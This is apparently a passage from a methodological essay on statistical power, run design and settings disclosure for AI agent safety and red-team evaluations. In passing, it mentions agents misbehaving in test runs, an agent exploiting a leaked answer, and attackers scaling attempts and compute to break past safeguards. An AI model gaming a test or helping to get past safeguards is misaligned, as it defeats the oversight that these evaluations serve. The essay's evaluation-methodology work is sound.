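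Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results from fewer runs, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the test. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Repeating each question can't reduce that variance.

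### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the two rates the tester wants to tell apart and on how often the tester accepts being wrong. The usual choice is 5% significance, meaning that a sweep of a setting with no effect finds one 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that a sweep finds a real effect of the chosen size 80% of the time. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of runs per setting is

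$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For 5% and 10%, the bracket is 1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.84 × 0.3708, or about 1.042. Its square is 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 435 runs per setting.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per setting |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
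| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |

A doubling is much harder to detect when the behavior is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight public safety benchmarks, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per model.

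The effort studies described earlier were also small for this purpose. Jha and colleagues had 168 runs of GPT-5 per effort level across both harnesses. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a behavior from 5% of runs at one level to about 14% at another, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Gloaguen and colleagues saw correct abstention rise by 4.3 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels on 200 cases. Detecting a real gain of that size would take nearly 2,000 independent runs per level.

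Comparing results task by task can reduce these numbers. A standard test for this is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two settings gave different results. It is included in *evalci*, a free software library by Chandrahas (2026). In the Terminal-Bench result described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight at xhigh effort. If each of the 13 changes were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time, so the net loss of three tasks is no evidence that xhigh effort made Sol worse.

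### What a test with no misbehavior shows

If an agent misbehaves in 3% of runs, the chance that 100 runs are all clean is 0.97^100, or about 5%. So 100 clean runs are still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. After $n$ clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$. This limit is 0.57% after 520 runs and 0.14% after 2,100.

Finding no incidents at one setting also shows little about whether settings differ. Suppose a tester sees no incidents in 100 runs at low effort and four in 100 at high effort. If effort made no difference, all four incidents would still occur at the same effort level, whether low or high, 12% of the time. The tester would need to see six incidents against none for that chance to fall below 5%.

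Kaur turns this arithmetic into a ladder of claims. She compares two possible rates, a worrying one and one half as high, and calculates how far a clean test should shift the odds toward the lower rate. With a worrying rate of $p$ and $n$ independent runs, a clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

With 520 runs and a worrying rate of 1%, the odds fall to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. At a rate of 0.1%, they fall only to 77% of it, so the test should barely change what a reader believes. The table gives the number of clean runs that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* requires for each claim.

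| Claim | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the worrying rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An agent with the worrying rate would look clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the regulator should use the last row under Kaur's rule. That is practical at 1% but usually not at 0.01%, where she recommends stating the upper limit and relying on other kinds of evidence.

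Her argument is also a response to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. If the worrying rate of misbehavior is 1%, a clean result in 520 runs is stronger evidence than a single failure, because an agent with that rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. If the worrying rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence. The argument applies only to misbehavior rates, since one genuine success is enough for a capability finding.

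The numbers in the ladder depend on Kaur's choice of a lower rate that is half the worrying one. If the lower rate is one tenth of the worrying one, testing for a worrying rate of 1% takes about 255 runs instead of 458. The numbers also depend on the test resembling real use. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. She notes that the prompts might still resemble real attacks, since she had only ordinary traffic to compare them with.

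#### Choosing tasks that reveal more

A tester can also learn more from each run by choosing tasks that a badly behaved agent would usually fail and a well-behaved one would usually pass. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure draws harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean trial then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the worrying rate of harm is 0.1%. If the procedure also drew harm from 90% of safe models, a clean trial would give no evidence. These rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires reference models known to be safe or unsafe.

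A doubling in the rate of misbehavior takes fewer runs to detect when misbehavior is already common, as it is on tasks with obstacles. This is a reason to sweep effort on those tasks. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40%, for example, takes 82 runs per effort level. The tester should then report the result as applying only to tasks with obstacles, because effort may have a different effect on ordinary ones.

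### Runs on the same task

All of these numbers depend on the runs being independent. Ten runs on one task are independent evidence about that task, but not about new ones. If the agent misbehaves only when it encounters a locked file, and one of 50 tasks has a locked file, 500 runs at ten per task include only one such situation.

The difference between the rate on the tested tasks and the rate on all similar tasks matters most when a test finds no incidents. With no incidents in 500 runs on 50 tasks, the upper limit for the rate on those 50 tasks is about 0.6%. But if 5.8% of all similar tasks made the agent misbehave every time, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 5% of the time. The 500 runs therefore can't rule out that roughly one in 17 new tasks would make the agent misbehave.

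*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives methods for both cases. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

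A common correction for related runs is to divide the number of runs by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are. The value of $\rho$ is 0 if two runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if runs on the same task always end the same way. With ten runs per task and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 500 runs give about as much information about new tasks as 263 independent runs. With $\rho = 0.3$, they give only about as much as 135. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test, where many questions referred to the same passage.

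The same problem makes some published counts hard to interpret. Kaur points to the Claude 2 model card, which reports that for 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than the refusal. A reader can therefore calculate the share of prompts that led to such a response, but not the share of responses. Similarly, an attacker's 100 attempts count as one trial if they build on each other.

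#### More tasks or more runs per task

In a sweep, the same tasks appear at every setting, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks, $n$, that such a comparison needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect, $K$ is the number of runs per task at each setting, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much results vary by chance between runs of the same task at settings A and B. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the effect of the setting varies from task to task. Extra runs average out the chance variation but don't change $\omega^2$. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

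The table shows the chance of detecting the difference between two settings with true misbehavior rates of 5% and 10%, calculated using the formula with 500 runs at each setting and $\rho$ = 0.1.

| Tasks × runs per task | Risky tasks are mostly the same at both settings | Risky tasks differ between settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 50 | 55% | 24% |
| 50 × 10 | 81% | 59% |
| 250 × 2 | 87% | 82% |

All three designs cost the same to run, so a tester who can get more tasks should add tasks before adding runs per task. A capability test is different, because an agent may need many runs to solve a hard task once.

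#### Hierarchical models

Test data often has several levels, with runs inside tasks and tasks inside groups such as hacking or fraud. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that ignoring these levels in the analysis can over- or underestimate what a model can do. A hierarchical model, like the one in the joint test by national institutes, accounts for them by estimating both the effect of the setting and how much the rates vary between tasks.

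A hierarchical model can also show where the variation comes from. NIST's summary compares two sets of questions on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical validity, the models were less consistent on each question, and difficulty varied less between questions. More runs per question would therefore help most with the logic questions, while more questions would help most with the table problems.

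### When settings affect each other

A sweep of one setting measures that setting's effect only at the values the tester chose for the others. In the joint test, for example, higher temperature lowered one model's success rate and had no clear effect on the other's. Someone who tested only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Kassianik and colleagues found a similar pattern with budgets. They replayed finished runs under a $0.80 cap and compared the scores with those at the full $2.10 cap. The table gives the gain from the larger budget in points, with a 95% interval.

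| Model | Hacking challenges | Investigation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | +2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | +6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |

On the hacking challenges the intervals don't overlap, so the effect of the budget seems to depend on the model. GPT-5.5's larger gain on the investigation questions could be due to chance, since the intervals there overlap. To get these intervals, the team repeatedly drew tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain each time. They kept each task's three runs together, so the intervals reflect differences between tasks.

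Effort and budget can also interact, because an agent at high effort uses up its tokens sooner. The success rates in the table are invented.

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 20% | 22% |
| High effort | 15% | 40% |

A tester who varied effort only at 1 million tokens would conclude that more thinking hurts. Checking for this interaction between effort and token budget takes no extra runs, because the logs of runs at the largest budget also give the results at smaller ones.

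Detecting other interactions takes about twice as many runs per combination as detecting a simple gap of the same size, because the tester has to compare two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a five-point interaction between rates near 5% and 10% takes roughly 870 runs in each of four combinations, or about 3,500 in all. Most testers can do only enough runs to detect large interactions.

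### A worked budget

Testing four effort levels and two temperatures on an open-weight model, with 50 tasks and ten runs of each task at every combination of settings, takes 4 × 2 × 50 × 10 = 4,000 runs. Kassianik and colleagues' hacking runs cost about $0.36 each with GPT-5.5 and $0.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices, the 4,000 runs would cost between $1,450 and $3,230. At $10 per run, the average for AISI's longest hacking runs, they would cost $40,000.

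A two-stage version takes less than half as many runs.

1. Run every combination once on each task, which takes 4 × 2 × 50 = 400 runs. Each effort level gets 100 runs and each temperature 200.
2. Keep the default effort level and the two levels with the highest misbehavior rates. Run these at the deployed temperature with ten new runs per task, which takes at most 3 × 50 × 10 = 1,500 runs.

The total is 1,900 runs, which cost between $690 and $1,540 at the lower prices. If the other temperature looked clearly worse in the first stage, the tester can add 500 runs at that temperature and the worst effort level.

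The screening stage can miss the level with the highest true rate. If the true rate is 10% at one level and 5% at the other three, the 10% level comes out clearly highest in about 77% of screenings with 100 independent runs per level. It is among the top two in about 92%, which is why it helps to keep two levels. The second stage has the power shown for 50 × 10 in the earlier table, so it will detect a doubling more often than not but will usually miss a rise of two or three points.

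Testers should report misbehavior rates only from the second stage, because they chose the levels in that stage for their high counts in the first. Using new tasks in the second stage is better still, in case a level looked bad only because of a few odd tasks. In a capability test, successes from both stages count.

### How a sweep goes wrong

#### Too few runs per level

If the true misbehavior rates at two levels are 5% and 10%, a sweep with 20 runs per level will show no more misbehavior at the worse level about 39% of the time. The usual sign of chance variation is a rate that goes up and down between neighboring levels without a pattern. Running one level twice checks for this directly. If the two results differ as much as results from different levels do, as they did for Gloaguen and colleagues, the sweep is too small.

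#### Picking the worst level after looking

Suppose the true rate is 5% at all four effort levels and the tester does 100 runs at each. The highest of the four measured rates will average about 7.3%. A tester who reports "up to 7% at high effort" is reporting a chance difference, and the measured rate will probably be lower when someone repeats the test.

Comparing every pair of four effort levels takes six comparisons, and if effort has no effect, at least one will look significant about 20% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this, and *evalci* applies it to every comparison made, not only the reported ones. With six comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. Chandrahas applied the method to published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were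 no longer significant. He had only overall scores, and results for each question might have separated more of the models.

The correction means each comparison needs more runs. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 670 runs per level with six comparisons and about 580 with three, so a tester should plan to compare each level only with the default unless there is a reason to do more.

#### Crashes and time limits counted as safe runs

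Suppose 5 of 100 runs at low effort contain misbehavior and none crash. At high effort, 30 runs hit a time limit before the agent does anything, and 5 of the other 70 contain misbehavior. Counting the 30 as safe gives a rate of 5% at both levels, but the high-effort rate is 7.1% among runs in which the agent acted. A difference between levels in the share of unfinished runs is a sign that they may be distorting the comparison. The tester can report a range for high effort, from 5% if all 30 would have been clean to 35% if all 30 would have contained misbehavior.

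The usual error in capability tests, counting a crash as a failure, also makes the agent look safer. Kassianik and colleagues counted six provider errors in 117 runs of MiniMax M3 as failures, which gave a score of 76.5%. Without those runs, it would have been about 81%. They included the errors to measure the model and its provider together, as a customer would experience them.

A second limit can also hide the effect of the limit being varied. When the team doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's dollar cap on the investigation questions, the number of runs that hit a separate 250-message limit rose from 8 to 14 out of 93. The score barely changed, but some runs couldn't use the larger budget.

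#### A model that changes during the sweep

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on the hacking challenges in early July 2026 and 87.2% two weeks later. Between the two runs, OpenAI verified the account Kassianik and colleagues were using, and the model then refused far less often. They don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the date and the provider's systems had changed too. Sol's score on the investigation questions fell over the same period, from 91.4% to 78.8%. If they had used low effort in the first run and high effort in the second, effort would have seemed to raise the hacking score by nearly 78 points.

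Running the levels in random order prevents this mistake but doesn't reveal the change. To detect it, the tester can repeat a few dozen runs at the default settings at the beginning, middle and end of the sweep. A jump in their success or refusal rate means the earlier and later runs aren't comparable.

#### A score that changes its meaning

A statistical test can show that two scores differ, but not that they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements of safety, and according to Kaur it concludes that the conditions for comparing them are rarely met. Changing a setting can break those conditions within a single sweep. For example, a judge may count gibberish at a high temperature as a refusal, or an agent at high effort may find a leaked answer. More runs would make the resulting difference look more certain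 without making the comparison valid.

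## Reporting the settings, and why they are often left out

Readers need to know the settings behind two scores to compare them. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark on finding security flaws in software, tested the model GLM-5.1 at three effort levels, with and without feedback on its attempts, with 60 runs in each condition. The pass rate was 3.3% at medium effort without feedback and 38.3% at high effort with feedback.

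### How often settings are missing

The largest count of missing settings is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 101,800 published results for 5,816 models. It checked whether each result came with a few basic settings, drawn from temperature, top-p, the cap on output tokens, the prompt and the reasoning setting. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a model's developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers had given 0.0% of the settings and the outside parties 16.6%.

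These figures probably overstate the problem. Reuel and colleagues used a shared database filled by contributors and conversion software, so a setting that a company published in a report but nobody copied into the database would count as missing. That could explain much of the 0.0%. Still, people who look up a score in the database don't get the setting, and they usually can't check the score against a second source, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain some of these gaps, but the audit doesn't show how many.

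*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming, using a language model to extract the settings from 4,766 full texts. Of the 524 papers on models that can reason, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied to the model tested, including the prompting strategy, the tools and the software around the model. That share rose from 0.60% of papers published in 2023 to 3.00% of those published in 2026.

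Some of these omissions are harmless, because someone who sends plain questions to a model may not think to report that the model had no tools. Leaving out the reasoning setting matters more, since the same script can run with reasoning on for one model and off for the next.

There is less evidence on agents. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same software repair tasks. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The teams behind the reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

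They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers, eight of them on agents, on how fully each described what its researchers ran. Each field got 1 if it was fully reported, 0.5 if partly reported and 0 if missing. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four others 0.66. On the model's settings, the agent papers averaged 0.56. Most papers gave a temperature, but they usually omitted the token cap per task, the random seed and the date of the runs. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the agents.

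The audit was a pilot, with one auditor making a single pass. For two of the agent papers, the auditor could read only the abstract and the public code page, which may have lowered those papers' scores. The scoring was lenient elsewhere, and one paper got full marks for its settings without stating a seed or a date. The eight agent papers date from before effort levels became common, so the audit can't show how often testers leave those out.

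No single audit checked effort, token budget, temperature and attempts together. Reuel and colleagues didn't check attempts, and the eight settings that Gringras and Salahshoor extracted include neither attempts nor a token budget.

### What makers report about their own tests

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is more closely related to agent safety tests. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, reviewed the safety reports of eight AI developers and recorded what each wrote about its elicitation. The table gives the entries on compute and attempts.

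| Maker and model | Thinking, tokens or time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; extended thinking in biological, chemical and alignment tests | Five per question (pass@5) on long virology tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | None listed | Twelve (pass@12) on hacking challenges; several runs on two software and machine-learning benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of 2 hours on AI research tasks | 10 to 50 in hacking tests; 50 retries in tests for deception |
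| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An entry in the table means only that the maker mentioned the measure somewhere. According to the institute, OpenAI listed extra training, scaffolding and prompting as methods it used "where relevant", without saying which tests each one applied to. The institute was also looking for measures that improve a model's performance, so the comparison doesn't show whether any maker stated its temperature.

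The institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers these makers, on November 8, 2025, so the comparison does not include system cards from 2026. At least one maker still reports attempts, as the Claude Opus 4.8 card mentioned earlier shows.

A second comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. If one company can publish a detail about its tests for chemical and biological misuse, the other two probably could too, so at least some of the omissions were probably avoidable.

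### Reasons with evidence behind them

#### Cost

Running an agent test at many settings is expensive. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for agents that extract facts from biology papers, says that several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, report single scores without a margin of error because agent tasks can involve long runs, outside software and paid access to models. The effort comparison in *SWE-Test* took 360 runs for one model (60 for each combination of three effort levels and two feedback conditions), so ten models would take 3,600.

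#### Access and deadlines

Outside testers also have little time and limited access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one access point, and the maker limits how many requests it accepts, so they reach the cap before they can run a large test. High effort, long runs and repeated attempts all use up the cap faster, so testers probably give them up first.

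Cost and access explain why testers try few settings, but not why they fail to record the ones they used, since a line such as "medium effort, 2 million tokens, one run per task" is easy to write. In the figures from Reuel and colleagues, the outside parties recorded more of their settings than the developers did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if cost and access were the reason.

#### Settings that the provider controls

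Testers can't report a value that the provider hides. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon ignores sampling settings and that developers can't switch off reasoning in xAI's reasoning models. The review concludes that tests at temperature 0 are not reproducible on these services, and that researchers should instead draw repeated samples at a recorded effort level.

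This explains why some papers leave out the temperature, but not why any leave out the effort level, which the tester either chooses or can look up. Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers reported temperature and sampling consistently over the years, while reporting of the newer settings lagged behind. Many researchers seem to have kept a habit from when temperature was the main choice. They still report it carefully, although many providers now fix it, and often leave out the effort level, which users can still change.

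#### Formats with no room for settings

Reuel and colleagues point out that leaderboards and model cards usually present a result as a model, a benchmark and a score. Even if a tester recorded the effort level, it is lost when the score is copied into a table without a column for it. It is easy to verify that leaderboards and model cards use this format, but it is a guess that the format also makes testers less careful about keeping the information in the first place.

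### Reasons that remain guesses

Perhaps testers never noticed the settings because their scripts ran at inherited defaults. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit fits this explanation, since they found omissions but no false statements about settings in the 12 papers. They recommend that harnesses save the settings automatically. But the omissions don't show whether researchers forgot the settings or preferred not to mention them, and none of the audits asked the researchers.

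Commercial interest may also explain why settings are left out. A developer gains from a high score on a benchmark that customers watch and from a low score on a test of dangerous skills, so it could choose generous settings for the benchmark and modest ones for the safety test. If it reported neither, readers couldn't tell. The evidence for this is weak. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that researchers leave out running costs because the costs would make their results look expensive, but they also observe that vendors tend to publish costs and academic papers tend not to. If commercial interest were the main cause, one would expect the reverse.

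Testers' dependence on the companies whose models they test may also matter. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He was explaining short deadlines and limited access, and didn't claim that testers leave out settings to please a company. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that limits on cost, access and reporting may go together, but say they did not test this.

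If testers leave out the settings because they forget, software that records them would fix most of the problem. But if makers prefer to be vague about them, only a requirement from a regulator, a customer or a journal would help.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase of Appendix 3.2, companies that sign must test with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what potential misusers could do and how the maker expects people to use the model. Examples include adapting the rate limits and the compute a model gets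 during the test.

This is close to the advice to copy the settings of the person whose use is at issue. But it is a rule about how to test, so a company could follow it with max effort and many attempts and still publish a system card that mentions neither. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories of the code give a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The regulator may therefore learn settings that the public never sees.

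In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The agency wants evaluations to be valid, transparent and reproducible, and writes that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge." Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary and presents the Princeton researchers' findings on how reliably agents behave.

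NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document released in July by the international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and tests of safeguards, the two kinds of test that matter most here. It says that its practices apply to many agent evaluations, but that these raise further questions about reliability, scaffolding and the test environment. It refers readers to other documents on those questions, including the NIST draft and METR's example protocol.

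#### Checklists from researchers

The main reporting checklist for dangerous-capability tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Outsiders can use it to grade how well a maker's model report describes benchmark tests for chemical and biological misuse. It grades only the description, so a weak test that is described well can still get a full score. It doesn't cover hacking or misbehavior tests.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that includes the exact model version, the date, the reasoning mode and effort, and the tools. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make it a condition of grants.

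*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers who attack a model repeatedly choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report success at each. They should also report how they generated the attacks, who judged them, when they stopped, whether the attempts depended on one another and how uncertain the result is.

A team that tests hacking agents or misbehavior therefore has no single checklist to follow. It can combine the effort and date items from VERSIO-AI with the attempt rules from *EvalSafetyGap*, but it has to add the token budget on its own.

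### Reporting performance against compute

Several researchers want testers to go beyond naming their settings. Noam Brown, who helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models, argues in a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single scores hide trends in both ability and safety, because performance depends more and more on how much compute a model uses while it works. He proposes reporting curves of performance against compute. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, to account for realistic use at high compute.

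In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, a May 2026 article, Tommaso Cerruti argues that a model that looks safe in a small test may be unsafe against an attacker with a large budget, because it is rational to spend a lot on an attack that pays well. He wants testers to estimate risk at several levels of attacker effort and to state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. Instead of writing "the model resists hijacking", testers might report that attackers failed with up to 100 attempts and $500 of compute per target.

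McFadyen and colleagues cite Cerruti, and they cite a 2025 report by the philosopher Toby Ord for the premise that scores on long tasks increasingly depend on how much compute the tester allows. They add that results at low spending are also worth reporting, because they show how many people could do what a well-funded group can do at high spending. A break-in that succeeds for $2 is a different threat from one that costs $20,000, even if the model reaches the same final score.

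Some testers already work this way. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of research tasks for agents, plots scores against cost in dollars and marks the best agent at each price. The UK institute, which recommends curves, now tests new models at several budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. It looks for a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve new tasks. It is also trying to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower ones.

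#### The case against

The first objection to requiring full curves is cost. A curve over token budgets needs only one set of runs, but those runs are long and expensive, and a curve over effort levels needs new runs at every level. If regulators or journals insisted on full curves, university groups might stop publishing such tests, and readers would have to rely more on the model makers. Regulators and journals could reasonably require curves only for the one or two capabilities that decide whether a release is safe, and just the settings for everything else.

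Comparing results is the harder problem, because two curves can be compared only if they share a horizontal axis. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro limit agents by minutes or turns rather than tokens. To work out the usual token budget for each, McFadyen and colleagues had to measure how many tokens their own agents had used by the time the published limit would have stopped them.

Effort levels make a worse axis, because the same level name can mean different amounts of thinking. *Age of LLM* (2026), which has 15 models play one another in a strategy game, requested "high" effort for all of them. GPT-5.5 received the level directly, while the software behind the Claude models converted it to a number of thinking tokens.

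Even with a shared axis, two models' curves can cross, so that one model is better at small budgets and the other at large ones. A leaderboard can't turn crossing curves into a ranking, and a single score hides the crossing. Publishing each model's curve together with its score at one agreed budget would keep the ranking and show the budgets at which it doesn't hold.

The last objection is that attackers can use a published curve of success against token budget to set their own. If a report shows that break-ins start to succeed at 30 million tokens, a criminal knows not to stop at 10 million. Similarly, attackers can use a curve of success against attempts to judge how many times to try to get past a safeguard.

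This is a drawback, but probably a small one for most results. Attackers who can reach the model can find the budget by trying, so the curve saves them only some failed runs. Defenders can use the same numbers to work out how quickly their monitoring has to react, and customers can use them to judge whether the model is safe enough for their purpose. Where a curve would reveal something unusually useful to attackers, such as a low-budget route to a serious biological threat, the maker could give it in full to regulators and outside testers and publish only the settings and the conclusion. The EU's Model Report already provides a channel for that.

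### A settings record for one finding

As an invented example, suppose a developer publishes this finding: "The agent solved 2 of 40 network break-in tasks (5%), so it offers attackers little help." The table records the settings for this test. Its last column gives what a reader can conclude from each line combined with the lines above it.

| Line | Entry | What the reader can now conclude |
|---|---|---|
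| Model and dates | Exact version name; runs on August 3–7, 2026 | The result applies to this version and may not hold for its successor. |
| Mode and effort | Standard mode; the script set no effort level, so the default, medium, applied; the model also offers high, xhigh, max and a pro mode | The score describes a customer who never changes the setting. An attacker would choose a higher one. |
| Token budget | 2 million per run, counting re-read text; no summarizing of old turns | Long attacks may not have fitted into a run. |
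| How runs ended | 2 solved, 22 hit the token limit, 6 refused, 10 gave a wrong answer | Only 10 of the 38 failures might show a lack of skill. |
| When tasks were solved | Both after 1 million tokens | The score was still rising at the cap, so 5% is a lower bound. |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Script asked for temperature 0; the provider ignores the setting and doesn't publish its own values | The runs were random to an unknown degree, and repeating them could give a different score. |
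| Attempts | One run per task, one answer per run | The agent would fail a task that it solves 20% of the time in four tests out of five. |
| Cost | About $0.60 per run | Many attackers could afford far longer runs and far more of them. |
| Other settings tried | Max effort, 20 million tokens and three runs each on 10 of the tasks; 4 solved at least once | The agent can do at least 4 of the 40 tasks, and nobody has tried the other 30 at these settings. |

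The lines show that the 5% applies to ordinary customers, while the sentence after it makes a claim about attackers. They don't show that the 5% was wrong. The maker could have written: "At medium effort, with 2 million tokens and one run per task, the agent solved 2 of 40 tasks. At max effort, with 20 million tokens and three runs per task, it solved 4 of the 10 tasks we tried. Both figures are lower bounds."

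The last line changes the conclusion most and is the easiest to leave out, since a tester may regard the extra runs as a side experiment. The temperature line gives both the temperature the script requested and the one the provider applied, since the two can differ.

For a misbehavior finding, the record should also include the figures recommended earlier, such as task completion, any step limit and the step at which each incident occurred. It should list them for every effort level tested, so that the maker can't publish only the results from the most flattering level. If the maker knows how many customers use each level, the record should include that too.

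Software can fill in most of this. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi published code, about 30 lines for each of two agent harnesses, that saves a settings file at the end of every run. Their sample file has lines for the temperature, step limit, number of runs per task and date, but none for reasoning effort, so a tester who adopts it should add one. Someone on the team still has to write by hand which other settings the team tried in earlier runs and why it chose the ones it published.
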